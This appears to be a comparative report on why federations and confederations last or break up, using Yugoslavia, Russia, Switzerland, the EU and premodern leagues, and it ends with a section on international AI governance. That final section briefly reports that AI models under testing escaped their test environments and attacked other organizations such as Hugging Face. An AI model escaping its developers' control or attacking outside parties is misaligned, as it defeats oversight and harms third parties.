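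By 1990 Yugoslavia had few safeguards left other than this kind of retaliation, in which members punish a breach by breaking the rules themselves. Bednar (2006), in *Valuing Exit Options*, calls it the one safeguard that every federation has, but warns that it is hard to aim and may escalate, and that unions relying on it alone tend to do badly.

Serbia then took money from the other republics through its own national bank. The National Bank of Yugoslavia decided how much money to create, and each republic's national bank issued credit within a quota. On 28 December 1990, according to a Mises Institute article, the Serbian parliament secretly ordered Serbia's bank to issue about $1.4 billion in credits. The federal government found out on 7 January. The Cato Institute's *World's Greatest Unreported Hyperinflation* puts the sum at more than half of all the new money planned for 1991.

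Cato describes the recipients of the new money as Milošević's friends, whereas *Serbia Assailed for Printing Money*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports Slovenia's accusation that Serbia used it to pay its debts. Either way, this was extreme free-riding. Serbia got the whole benefit of the money, but inflation spread the cost over everyone who held dinars. Serbia and its provinces had a little over two-fifths of Yugoslavia's population, so if the cost fell evenly, people in the other republics bore nearly three-fifths of it. The federal government ordered Serbia to withdraw the currency, but the Los Angeles Times expected the order to have little effect because the money was already in circulation.

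Slovenia's prime minister, Lojze Peterle, said that Serbia was "robbing" the other republics, and he threatened to issue a separate currency. Cato argues that the affair strengthened the Slovene and Croatian leaders' resolve to leave. That is plausible, but the affair cannot have started the move to independence, because Slovenes had voted overwhelmingly for it on 23 December, five days before the Serbian parliament gave its order.

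Others did the same before the end of the year. A Vreme News Digest Agency article reports that Croatia, which was still using the dinar in the autumn of 1991, issued about six billion more dinars than its quota allowed. *Killing Off Dinar* (1991), from the same agency, reports that in October, after Slovenia had introduced its own currency, a German mark briefly cost 70 dinars in Zagreb, the Croatian capital. The official rate had been seven at the start of 1990.

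### An army without a commander

The Yugoslav People's Army wanted to keep the country together. Serbs and Montenegrins made up well over half of its officers, though in early 1991 most of its generals still saw themselves as Yugoslavs and communists. In March they asked the presidency to declare a state of emergency, which would have let them disarm the forces that Slovenia and Croatia were building. Milošević's bloc needed a fifth vote, but Bosnia's member, Bogić Bogićević, himself a Serb, voted against the motion and it failed. The generals had threatened to act, but without legal authorization they did not stage a coup. Kosovo's member had also broken with the bloc, and Serbia replaced him within weeks.

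On 15 May it was Croatia's turn to chair the presidency, but Milošević's bloc refused to support the Croatian member, Stjepan Mesić, who received only four votes. The presidency was the army's commander-in-chief, and for the next six weeks its members could not agree on a chairman.

Slovenia and Croatia declared independence on 25 June. Slovenia took over the border posts, where federal customs officers had been collecting duties. The federal prime minister, Ante Marković, sent about 2,000 soldiers with some police and customs officers to take the posts back. Slovenian troops surrounded barracks and blocked roads. The fighting ended within ten days, with fewer than a hundred dead. In July the presidency voted to withdraw the army from Slovenia. Serbia supported the withdrawal because few Serbs lived in Slovenia and Milošević did not want to fight for it.

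In Croatia, by contrast, about one in eight people were Serbs, and many had already taken up arms against the government. The army moved from separating the two sides to fighting openly for the Serbs. In October the four members of Milošević's bloc declared that they alone would exercise the presidency's powers. About 20,000 people died in Croatia's war, which lasted until 1995, and about 100,000 in Bosnia, where nearly a third of the population was Serb. Macedonia, which had a small Serb minority, left peacefully, and the army had gone by the spring of 1992.

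Hamilton expected that a union using force against its members would split into two camps. Yugoslavia fits this fairly well, except that one camp inherited the federal army. The union's eight members commanded the army jointly through a committee, so none could lawfully use it against the rest, but nobody could use it for the union as a whole either. When the committee broke up, the army followed the republic that most of its officers came from and that would go on paying them.

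### Russia's bargains in the 1990s

The Russian Federation became independent in December 1991 with a weak government and many regions, or "subjects of the federation". Kincaid counts 89 in *Comparative Observations*. Some were ordinary provinces. Others, the republics named after an ethnic group, had more rights. Boris Yeltsin, campaigning against the Soviet leadership in 1990, had told the republics to take as much sovereignty as they could swallow.

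Several republics took Yeltsin at his word. Tatarstan, an oil-producing republic on the Volga, voted for sovereignty in March 1992 and refused to sign the treaty Moscow was offering all the regions. Tatarstan and some other republics kept most of the taxes they collected, and by 1993 about thirty regions were withholding payments. Tax offices were formally federal, but their staff depended on governors for housing and offices. A federal law taxing individuals therefore did not have the effect Hamilton had expected, because such a law works only if the people who collect the tax answer to the central government.

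Moscow made concessions to the most defiant regions one at a time. A treaty of February 1994 recognized Tatarstan as a state "united with" Russia, and related agreements let it keep a far larger share of taxes than other regions and control much of its oil. By 1998 Yeltsin had signed treaties with 46 regions. Chechnya had declared independence in 1991, and Russia invaded it in December 1994. The Russian army lost that war and withdrew in 1996.

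According to an undated Hoover Institution essay on Russian federalism, both levels of government were at fault. Moscow changed the rules after the fact and penalized regions that did well. Regions reacted by hiding revenue and resisting federal policies, including ones that would have helped everyone. Different levels of government taxed the same things, so the total tax burden grew too heavy. Because regions expected Moscow to rescue them, they had little reason to spend carefully.

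The treaties kept Tatarstan in the federation without a war. But they gave each region that signed its own privilege to defend, instead of setting common limits on the central government. When Moscow later cancelled one region's treaty, the others lost nothing, and the regions without treaties had always resented the treaties.

### How Moscow took the powers back

Vladimir Putin became president in 2000. That May he grouped the regions into seven federal districts, each under a presidential envoy. Five of the seven envoys were generals from the army, police or security services. The envoys supervised the federal officials who had come under governors' control. Prosecutors made regions rewrite thousands of laws that conflicted with federal ones.

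Governors sat in the upper house of parliament, the Federation Council, where they could reject federal bills and had immunity from prosecution. Putin proposed to give their seats to appointed representatives. They voted the bill down in June 2000, then accepted a softened version in July, when it was clear that the lower house had the votes to override them. The last governors left the chamber at the start of 2002. A separate law let the president dismiss governors after a court ruled that they had broken federal law.

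In September 2004 terrorists seized a school in Beslan, in the North Caucasus, and more than 330 people died. Putin responded by ending the election of governors, though elections had played no part in the attack. From then on he nominated each governor for the regional parliament to approve, and he could dissolve a parliament that kept rejecting his nominees.

Elections for governor returned in 2012 after large protests in Moscow. Candidates had to collect signatures from 5 to 10 per cent of the region's local councillors, in at least three-quarters of its districts. The ruling party, United Russia, held most council seats, so a serious opponent could rarely stand without its help. The president could still dismiss a governor and appoint an acting one, who then ran with the advantages of office.

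Most of the bilateral treaties had ended by 2003. Tatarstan negotiated a new ten-year treaty in 2007, but it granted few real privileges. In 2017 Tatarstan's parliament asked Putin to extend it, but he let it lapse that summer. Later that year Tatarstan had to stop requiring all schoolchildren to study Tatar.

Tax revenue also shifted to Moscow. Regions and municipalities kept roughly half of Russia's tax revenue at the end of the 1990s and roughly a third by the middle of the next decade. (The lower figure that *Designing Federalism* gives for 1997 covers all government revenue.) Moscow began taking all value added tax in 2001 and gradually increased its share of the oil and gas extraction tax until it took all of it in 2010. It returns some of this money to the regions as grants and decides their size and conditions.

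By this report's definition, Russia stopped being a federation at some point. Its 1993 constitution still lists powers for the regions, but the centre can replace the people who exercise them.

### What members lose when exit is costly

The outcome in both countries depended partly on how dangerous it was to leave. De Figueiredo and Weingast added this danger to their game of contributions, in which a member can contribute, default or leave. A member that leaves suffers a one-off loss, mainly the expected damage from a war, and all further dealings end.

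Suppose each member pays 1 to the centre every year. The centre returns x of it as common goods and keeps the rest. Because joint provision is efficient, each unit returned is worth θ to the member, where θ is more than 1. Let c be the cost of leaving and δ the weight on next year's gains. A member that stays gets θx − 1 every year, and a member that leaves loses c once. Staying is at least as good when

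(θx − 1)/(1 − δ) ≥ −c,

which rearranges to

x ≥ (1 − c(1 − δ))/θ.

The right-hand side is the least that the centre can return without driving the member out, and it falls as c rises.

There is also a most that members can demand. If they ask for too much, the centre does better by keeping everything for a year and letting the union end. De Figueiredo and Weingast assume that a departing member's exit cost goes to the centre, for example as a payment to avoid an attack. The centre then prefers to keep the union going only if x is no more than 1 − (1 − δ)(1 + δc). With θ = 2 and δ = 0.9, both limits fall as leaving gets more expensive:

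| Cost of leaving | Least the centre can return | Most the members can get | Member's yearly gain between these limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 to 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.72 | −0.20 to 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.54 | −0.40 to 0.08 |

The numbers are illustrative. When members can leave without loss, none can end up worse off than it would be alone. When leaving means a one-time loss of 4, a member may stay and lose 0.4 every year, because losing 0.4 a year forever is as bad as losing 4 at once. Even the best bargain available to it then gives it almost nothing.

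In the model, the centre takes most from the members that would find it hardest to leave. If the centre designs the union, it gives itself as much power as the most vulnerable member will accept, which is at least as much as the members would grant if they designed it. De Figueiredo and Weingast conclude that a centre has an interest in making exit difficult.

Bednar reaches nearly the opposite advice. In her model, members keep the rules because breaking them brings a period of punishment, and a member with a tolerable alternative would rather leave than endure it. The others therefore have to punish lightly, so more members cheat and the union produces less for everyone. A member gains from an exit option only if it would do better outside than in a well-run union. Otherwise, she argues, members should bind themselves to the union as tightly as they can.

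In Bednar's model, members share the benefits of the union and worry that other members will cheat. In De Figueiredo and Weingast's model, the centre keeps whatever members cannot force it to return. Making exit difficult therefore makes sense for members that have another way to constrain the centre, such as courts or votes, but is dangerous for those that don't.

### The model and Russia

de Figueiredo and colleagues apply the approach to Russia in their 2007 article. They suggest that when the centre is too strong it can extract more, and the benefits of keeping up the federal bargain disappear. They also see strong parallels between Russia and the United States under the Articles of Confederation.

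The parallel with the Articles fits the 1990s well. Regions held back money, pointed to neighbours who paid less, and faced a government too weak to make them pay. The claim about a strong centre fits what came later. Moscow began a second war in Chechnya in the autumn of 1999 and this time won. The war killed many thousands of civilians. After that, every governor could see that trying to leave could mean war, and no region has tried. Moscow then took revenue and powers from the regions, as the model predicts when c is high.

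Oil is an obvious rival explanation. The price of crude roughly tripled between early 1999 and the autumn of 2000, so the government grew rich while it was showing how far it would go to stop a region from leaving. Russia's history alone is not enough to separate the two effects. Oil also breaks the model's assumption that the centre depends on what members hand over and loses everything if it drives them away. Russia's federal government could collect revenue from a handful of companies and at the export pipelines, and by 2008 nearly half of its revenue came from oil and gas. The regions had previously used withholding taxes as a weapon, but this was now much less effective.

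Not every region lost. Most are poor and receive more from the federal budget than they would raise alone, so their governors had little reason to defend the privileges of Tatarstan or the oil provinces. The model treats the centre's surplus as lost to the members, but Moscow spent part of it on keeping most of them content.

### The model and Yugoslavia

Yugoslavia fits the model less well. Leaving was damaging for Croatia and ruinous for Bosnia, so the centre should have been able to take a great deal from them, but the federal government could hardly collect its budget. In the model, the centre is a single player that decides what to take and controls the use of force. Yugoslavia's centre was a group of members with vetoes, and the committee that controlled the army was split four to four. Nobody at the centre could order the army to act, so having an army did not raise the centre's share.

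Slovenia behaved more as the model predicts. It could leave easily because it had few Serbs, a border with Austria and Italy, and export trade with Western Europe, and it bargained hard and left early. But it had been the richest republic for decades and had paid more per head into the common funds than any other, whereas the model predicts the best terms for the members that can leave most easily. Slovene firms had a protected market in the rest of the country, which may have been worth the contributions. By 1990 the boycott and the collapse of the dinar had reduced that benefit (a lower θ in the model), and the fall of communism in neighbouring countries had made leaving more attractive (a lower c).

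Bednar's model explains the quarrels of 1990 better. Once Slovenia and Croatia could imagine a decent future outside Yugoslavia, Serbia's boycott gave them another reason to leave instead of making them comply.

Yugoslavia's constitution made it harder to judge the consequences of leaving. The political scientist Georg Vanberg notes that very few constitutions contain a secession clause. Yugoslavia's mentioned the right of its nations to secede in the preamble, but Article 5 required every republic and province to agree to a change of borders. It set no procedure or deadline for leaving, and it did not specify what a departing republic would owe or what would happen to people who wanted to stay in Yugoslavia. Britain, by contrast, had a set procedure for leaving the EU.

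In the model, everyone knows the cost of exit, so members either stay or accept that cost and leave, and nobody fights. The Yugoslav wars happened because governments misjudged one another or did not mind the harm war would do. Nationalism contributed much to both. Milošević and Franjo Tuđman, who became Croatia's president in 1990, gained votes from the conflict, while other people suffered much of the harm. Many Croats and Slovenes also wanted a state of their own for its own sake. Treating that wish as a negative cost of leaving would let the model fit any outcome.

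The model has no parties either, although the League of Communists had held Yugoslavia together more firmly than its constitution had. The League broke up in January 1990, when the Slovene delegates walked out of its congress. *If Hamilton and Madison Were Merely Lucky* argues that *The Federalist* also underrated how much parties would help integrate the American union. Yugoslavia's republics then held free elections one by one during 1990, but the country never held a federal election, in which Marković, who was popular in much of the country, might have done well.

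## What the lasting unions share, and what the evidence can show

Yugoslavia and Russia had much of what Hamilton thought a union needed, including federal laws that applied directly to individuals and a central army, but neither stayed a federation. The tables below compare them with six other unions. A member's size is its share of the population, except under the Swiss treaty and in the German Confederation, where it is its share of the troop quotas.

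| Union | Whom the law binds | Centre's revenue | Armed force | Largest member | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Confederation, 1781–89 | States | Requisitions | State militias, tiny central force | Virginia, about 20% | Became a federation |
| United States since 1789 | Individuals | Own taxes, no cap on rates | Shared with states at first, now mostly federal | Virginia, 19% in 1790; California, 12% now | Lasted, after a civil war |
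| Swiss treaty, 1815–48 | Cantons | Mostly fixed contributions | Cantonal contingents | Bern, 14% | Became a federation after a civil war |
| Switzerland since 1848 | Individuals | Own taxes, main rates capped | Cantonal contingents at first, now a federal militia | Zurich, 18% now | Lasted |
| German Confederation, 1815–66 | Governments | Contributions | Members' contingents | Austria, 31% | Dissolved in war |
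| European Union (from 1958) | Governments and individuals | Mostly contributions, under a ceiling | Members' own armies | Germany, 19% now | Lasted, one member left |
| Yugoslavia, 1974–91 | Individuals, largely through the republics | Customs duties and contributions | Federal army under a joint presidency | Serbia with its provinces, over 40% | Dissolved in war |
| Russia since 1991 | Individuals | Own taxes, no cap on rates | Federal army | Moscow, under 10% | Centralized |

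| Union | Who must agree to an amendment | Penalties for a member | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Confederation | Congress and every state | None | No provision |
| United States | Two-thirds of Congress, three-quarters of the states | Lawsuits, loss of grants | Not without the others' consent |
| Swiss treaty | Every canton | None set out | No provision |
| Switzerland | A majority of voters and of cantons | Lawsuits, loss of federal money | No right to leave |
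| German Confederation | Every member | A deadline, then occupation | Forbidden |
| European Union | Every member | Letters, judgments, fines, loss of funds | Legal, with a two-year deadline |
| Yugoslavia | All eight assemblies | None that worked | Mentioned, with no procedure |
| Russia | Large majorities in parliament, two-thirds of the regions | Loss of grants, dismissal of governors | No right to leave |

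### What goes with survival

The amendment rule best matches the outcomes. Five of the unions required every member's consent to amend their founding terms, and four ended in a breach of their own rules. The American and Swiss reformers ignored the unanimity requirement, Prussia declared the German treaty broken, and Slovenia and Croatia left without the other republics' agreement. When one member can block every reform, the others must break the rules or abandon the reform. The EU is the exception, perhaps because its courts and majority votes allow a good deal of change between treaties.

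The unions that lasted also have penalties stronger than a letter of complaint but short of military force, and their members can act against the centre too. American states sue the federal government, EU governments can challenge the Commission in court, and eight Swiss cantons can force a national vote on a federal law. Russia also has graded penalties, but in practice only Moscow can use them.

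Both unions that dissolved had a member with well over a quarter of the troops or people. A large member does not always bring a union down, however. West Germany had about a third of the European Economic Community's population in 1958, though it also had American troops on its soil and an army under NATO command. Several members acting together can threaten a union as much as one large member can. The eleven states that seceded from the United States had 29 per cent of its people. A union of small members can also centralize, as Russia did.

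In the lasting unions, the centre can make laws that bind individuals directly. The three early confederations lacked this power, but Yugoslavia and Russia had it too. None of the other features distinguishes the lasting unions from the rest. The EU has no army and gets most of its money from members' contributions, while Russia's centre has had taxes and an army throughout. Members may leave the EU but not Switzerland, and both unions have lasted.

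These patterns are suggestive at best. If each of the seven features could take only two values, there would be 128 possible combinations, but there are only eight historical cases. The cases are also not independent. Two countries are each counted twice, before and after a reform, and the Swiss of 1848 borrowed their two-chamber parliament from the Americans.

### Safeguards that cover for one another

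Jenna Bednar argues in *Constituting the Robust Federation* (2008) that no single safeguard is perfect or sufficient, but that several together can make up for one another's weaknesses.

Her starting point is that all governments in a federation, the centre included, are tempted to cheat, even if they want the same things. Many scholars blame the break-up of federations on differences between their members, but Bednar (1997), in *Federalisms*, points out that people choose federation because they differ. In her model, each of n governments, counting the centre as one, chooses a level of compliance a between 0 and 1 and receives

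β × (the sum of everyone's compliance) + (1 − a),

where β is its share of what compliance produces. Complying costs a government 1 and brings it only β, which is less than 1. If everyone can see who complied, and cheating ends cooperation for good, full compliance can last when

β ≥ 1/(1 + δ(n − 1)),

where δ is again the weight on next year's gains. This is the condition from the game of requisitions in another form, with the centre now among the players. For ten members and a centre with δ = 0.9, β need only be 0.1.

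Uncertainty makes cooperation harder because governments see results, and a bad result may come from cheating or from bad luck, such as a poor harvest that cuts tax receipts. They then have to decide how much evidence justifies retaliation, which also hurts the governments that retaliate. Suppose a trade war would cost each side 10 and a state has cheated its neighbour of 1. Unless the neighbour expects many more such breaches, it will put up with this one, so a state can get away with a lot of cheating if it cheats in small amounts.

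Bednar therefore wants milder safeguards for smaller breaches. Divided institutions, such as a second chamber, can stop a bad bill but are less useful against an executive that acts without a new law. Courts can rule on small breaches with little disruption, but they are slow and depend on others to carry out their judgments. Voters can remove a whole government, but only at elections, and they may reward an encroachment that brings good results. Party leaders can discipline colleagues at another level of government, unless they support the breach themselves.

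Bednar explains a drawback of adding safeguards in *Redundancy* (2008), a later chapter of the same book. A safeguard reacts when events appear to pass some threshold. Governments exploit the union if it reacts too rarely, but members become frustrated and find independence more attractive if it reacts too often.

Using several safeguards together catches more breaches but also punishes more innocent governments. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a court catches 60 per cent of real breaches, voters 50 per cent and party leaders 30 per cent, each independently of the others. The court alone misses 40 per cent, while all three together miss only 14 per cent. But if each also punishes an innocent government one time in twenty, again independently, at least one of them will punish an innocent government about one time in seven.

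The assumption that safeguards fail independently matters a great deal. In Serbia in 1989, one leadership took over the party, the provinces and their seats in the federal presidency within about two years, so safeguards that looked separate failed together. In Russia after 2000, the Kremlin weakened the upper house, the governors and regional elections in turn. Poland's government gained control of its Constitutional Tribunal, but it did not control the EU's court, the Commission's money or, in the end, the voters.

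Nearly every union has some courts, elections and parties, so Bednar's theory is hard to test unless it specifies how much of each is enough. It does suggest that a union can survive losing one safeguard but is in danger when it loses several at once. The Polish, Yugoslav and Russian cases fit this idea, but they only weakly confirm it because it was partly drawn from them.

### The case for parties

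William Riker, an American political scientist who helped found the modern study of federalism, put much more weight on parties. *Conceptualizing, Measuring, and Theorizing Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations* (Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues, 2019) quotes his claim that "one can measure federalism by measuring parties". If national leaders choose the candidates for governor, the governors will seldom resist them, whatever the constitution provides, but national leaders have to bargain when local politicians control the parties.

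Filippov and colleagues develop this into advice for people who design constitutions, distinguishing three levels of design. Most negotiators concentrate on the first, the clauses about members, such as their seats in parliament, their powers and whether they may secede. The second is the structure of the national government, including the powers of the executive and the courts. Neither level explains why politicians would obey the constitution as a whole. For that, designers have to look at a third level they usually neglect, the laws and local institutions that shape political careers and parties.

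Filippov and colleagues favour an integrated party system, in which national and local politicians need each other. A candidate for the national parliament relies on local party workers to bring out the vote. A candidate for mayor gains from a popular national party and may hope to sit in parliament one day. Neither wants to wreck the other's level of government, so both have reasons to keep the federal bargain even when no court enforces it.

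Some of the failures fit this account well. The League of Communists held Yugoslavia together until the party split by republic, and Filippov and colleagues think that similar mechanisms kept the Soviet Union going for seventy years. In the United States, the Democratic Party broke into northern and southern wings in 1860, months before South Carolina seceded. But a party split may be a symptom of a deeper conflict. The quarrel over slavery would have threatened the union even if the Democrats had agreed on a candidate.

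Russia shows that integration can also end a federation. United Russia connects politicians at every level, but their careers depend on the president far more than his depends on them. The party has helped hold the country together by making regional leaders obedient. Integration protects a federation's members only if national leaders have something to lose when they offend local ones.

The party explanation fits the EU less well. The EU's parties are loose alliances of national ones, and few voters could name them, yet governments obey most court judgments. Filippov and colleagues expected that without a major overhaul the EU would not work as efficiently as the American or German federation. The EU's survival does not refute that claim about efficiency, but it does suggest that courts and shared economic interests can hold a union together without integrated parties.

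Bednar counts parties among her safeguards, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether the other safeguards work without them. The disputes over the National Guard in 2025 favour Bednar, because governors of the opposing party and the courts restrained President Trump, while his own party did little to stop him.

### Six federations over two centuries

A union can survive while its members lose most of their powers. To see how far this has happened, Dardanelli and colleagues measured how power was divided between the central government and the members in Australia, Canada, Germany, India, Switzerland and the United States, from each federation's founding to 2010.

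For every tenth year they scored 22 policy fields, such as schools, defence and agriculture, on a scale from 1 (the central government alone) to 7 (the members alone). Each field got one score for making law and another for administering it. Five more scores covered money, including the share of revenue that members raised themselves and the conditions attached to federal grants. Each federation therefore had 49 scores at each date, and the full set has 3,871. The scores depend on the coders' judgement, so the team reviewed one another's work and surveyed outside experts.

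Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations*, report the results. Both Switzerland and the United States began highly decentralized in law-making, administration and money. After that, the three moved at different speeds:

- **Law-making.** Every change in Switzerland moved power to the centre, and so did 89 per cent of the changes in the United States. By 2010 both countries scored around 3, which means that the central government predominates.
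- **Administration.** Power moved much less. Cantons and states increasingly carry out federal policies, even in the United States, where the two levels had once worked largely apart.
- **Money.** This changed least. Cantons and states still raise a large proportion of their own revenue, although the federal grants they do receive come with many conditions.

Most of these shifts were small. Across the six federations, more than three-quarters of the changes in law-making were of a single point. The busiest decades were the 1870s in Switzerland and the 1930s, 1970s and 1980s in the United States. Wars and economic crises sometimes sped up centralization, but many centralizing steps happened without either, and governments sometimes gave back much of the power they had taken in wartime.

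Canada went the other way. It started out more centralized than the United States or Switzerland and had as many decentralizing changes in policy as centralizing ones. By 2010 it was about a point less centralized in law-making than the other five. Dardanelli and colleagues attribute this chiefly to Quebec, where many people regard themselves as a separate nation. Canada's provinces are also few and mostly large, with weak economic ties to one another.

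Constitutional design had much less influence than its advocates might hope. Neither the number of members nor a clause reserving unlisted powers to them made much difference to how far a federation centralized. Australia and Switzerland both require a popular vote on constitutional amendments, and both centralized a great deal. Riker's party explanation also got only limited support. Swiss and American parties were less national than Australian or German ones, but both countries centralized heavily, while India's parties became much more regional without a matching shift of power to its states. (The team had to estimate how national the parties were, because it had no consistent figures over time.)

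The finding about design is narrower than it sounds. Dardanelli and colleagues also found strong evidence that judges' views shaped the balance of power in Australia, Canada and the United States, but they class these views as politics rather than as an institutional feature. But deciding whether a federation should have a constitutional court, and who appoints its judges, is part of designing its institutions.

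### Stable, or slow to centralize?

The trend in law-making could mean that lasting federations are still on their way to central rule. Dardanelli and colleagues take this possibility seriously, because a federation whose members cannot make their own laws is no longer a federation in any useful sense.

The scale gives a rough idea of the speed of centralisation. The American score for law-making fell by at most four points between 1790 and 2010, since the scale stops at 7 and the score ended around 3. At that pace, the remaining two points would take at least 110 years. The same calculation for Switzerland gives at least 80 years. These figures are not forecasts. In all six federations, members keep a strong hold on schools and policing, and since 1980 Germany and India have moved slightly back towards their members.

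The scores also measure how much power members have, not how secure it is. In Switzerland, most transfers of power were made by constitutional amendment, so a majority of cantons had to agree. That requirement stopped the article on family policy in 2013, although many other proposals passed. In the United States, much of the shift came through rulings by the Supreme Court, which is part of the federal government. The two countries have similar scores, but Swiss cantons have more say than American states over further transfers of power.

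Switzerland has remained stable while steadily centralizing, which is possible as long as the members consent. State powers are less secure in the United States, where the states rely heavily on judges chosen by the president and the Senate. Still, the rule against commandeering and the states' own revenue give them some independence that Congress cannot simply take away. Russia's regions lost the security of their powers within about five years of 2000, which suggests that a sudden loss of safeguards is more dangerous than a gradual shift in who makes the laws.

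### The unions that nobody counts

Dardanelli and colleagues chose federations that were long-established, constitutionally stable and continuously democratic. This sample suits the study of long trends, but it cannot show why federations last, because it includes only survivors. Testing whether residual powers or referendums save some federations from early collapse would require comparing them with federations that did collapse.

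Many federations have failed. Nigeria's first federal republic lasted from 1960 until a military coup in 1966, and its second from 1979 to 1983. Czechoslovakia split up, although Filippov and colleagues note that its conflicts were arguably milder than those in some federations that survived. *Authoritarianism, democracy and de/centralization in federations*, a later work by Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues, extends the scoring to Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and Pakistan. This reduces the bias towards stable democracies, but all five federations still exist.

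Outside threats make it hard to tell how much a union's constitution contributed to its survival. Riker thought federations usually begin as bargains between politicians who want protection or military strength. A threat may therefore create a union, influence its constitution and hold it together afterwards. Western Europe built its shared courts under American protection and in fear of the Soviet Union. Yugoslavia, which had also feared a Soviet invasion, fell apart as that danger faded, but its economy and ruling party were collapsing in the same years. Switzerland and the EU have lasted more than three decades since the Cold War ended, which counts in favour of their institutions.

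Age also matters. The EU, which began in 1958 as the European Economic Community, is 68 years old, four years younger than the American federation was when the Civil War began.

### How long confederations last

Older confederations offer many more cases. Anthropologist Jennifer Birch's peer-reviewed article *Premodern Confederacies* (2022) compares examples from North America, the Near East, Europe, Korea and Mexico. They lasted about 250 years on average. The old Swiss Confederation, which began in 1291, lasted about 500 years. The Boeotian League in ancient Greece and the Shahsevan, a confederacy of nomadic tribes in Iran, lasted about a century each.

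Their ends were as varied as those of the modern unions. Some became kingdoms, including Koguryŏ in Korea, where the elected office of supreme commander became hereditary. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, suspended their league in 1777 because its nations could not agree whether to stay neutral or side with Britain in the American Revolutionary War. Many others lost to a stronger neighbour, as the old Swiss Confederation did when France invaded in 1798. A design that keeps members in balance can still leave them too weak to defend themselves.

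The average is less reliable than it looks, because Birch chose the cases to illustrate an argument about cooperation, not as a sample, and because the dates are uncertain. The article lists the confederacy around the Maya city of Mayapan as lasting about 400 years, but it dates the founding to between 1150 and 1300 and the end of regional unity to the city's fall in the mid-fifteenth century. On those dates, the confederacy lasted about 150 to 300 years.

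Short-lived confederations are also less likely to leave a trace. Gibson (2011), in *Chiefdom Confederacies and State Origins*, suggests that most confederacies of chiefdoms rose and declined before anyone in their region kept written records. This can greatly inflate the average lifespan of the known cases. Suppose half of all confederations last 20 years and half last 200, for a true average of 110. If historians' chance of hearing of one is proportional to its lifespan, the average among the known cases is about 184.

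Researchers have studied states more systematically. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) describes a study of the longevity of 324 premodern states over five millennia. The study used methods from medical research on the risk of death in ageing people. These methods estimate how the risk of ending changes with age, which is more informative than an average lifespan. A similar study of confederations would need consistent start and end dates, and would have to include as many short-lived confederations as possible.

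The longest list of confederations is less reliable than Birch's article. *Why Do Confederations Survive Longer and Better than States*, a self-published text by Whitaker, gives an average lifespan of 313 years for 55 confederations and 150 to 220 years for states. Whitaker uses the list to promote a political programme and counts several kinds of survival, including cultural survival after conquest. The averages also come from separate lists that may define an ending differently. The list may help someone find cases to date properly, but it is not good evidence that confederations outlast states. Birch, who looked at fewer cases more closely, thinks confederacies gave up some of the stability a state can offer in order to preserve their members' autonomy.

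## Shared rules on AI among states and companies

Birch's confederacies gave up some stability to keep their members' autonomy, and some writers on advanced AI recommend a similar trade-off. They fear a race among companies and states to build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every kind of thinking. They also fear that an authority strong enough to stop the race could rule everyone else.

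### Limits without a single ruler

A developer that slows down alone mostly gives the lead to a rival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The two countries could instead agree to limit the size of training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. Each would want proof that the other was complying, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how they could get it.

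One way to end such a race is to form a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy and controls the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. It could be a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic.

Bostrom also counts some self-enforcing moral codes as singletons, even without a government behind them. Suppose followers of a code must favour one another over outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can see who else does, outsiders gain by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. Bostrom then calls it a singleton if it is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world.

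The word "singleton" therefore covers more than central rule, and a negarchy (Deudney's order of mutual restraint) could be one if it coordinated enough of what people do. A treaty that only limited AI training would coordinate far too little to qualify. Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could solve global coordination problems such as arms races, which supports strong shared rules as much as it supports a ruler. His main worry is that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. People can leave a badly governed state, and its neighbours can overtake it or set it an example, but a bad world order would leave people nowhere to go and no neighbours to learn from. A bad code that everyone enforced would also be hard to escape.

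MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, argue that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. By AGI they mean AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. If such systems improved themselves very quickly, whoever controlled them might be able to disarm every other country. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore prefer that several democratic governments share control. They suppose that one leader in five would want to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders had to agree, the chance that all four would want this would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent.

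That calculation treats the leaders' ambitions as independent, but allied governments face the same crises and often copy one another. If there were a 5 per cent chance of a crisis that gave all four leaders such ambitions at once, the total risk would be about 5 per cent, some thirty times the calculated figure. One reader of the article made the related point that global institutions should be able to survive several failures at once.

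### Whom the rules of 2026 bind

The European Union's AI Act binds companies. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission can use these powers without a member government acting first, so they come closer than most EU law to Hamilton's idea of law that acts on persons rather than states.

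The Commission has started by asking model providers for information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. During the summer, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped from their test environments and attacked other organizations, including Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The AI Office asked both companies about this in October and sent more specific questions in November. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* describes the October requests as an investigation, but in November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, still spoke of investigations as a possible next step, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

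The incidents showed how hard it is for the Commission to find out what is happening. Companies must report serious incidents and had reported some, but Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of others from the press. She added that companies do not always know what their own agents, AI systems that act with little supervision, are doing. The Commission also has few people to investigate, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

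The act's scope is also uncertain. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that it does not apply during testing but does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. A company that disagrees can take the question to court.

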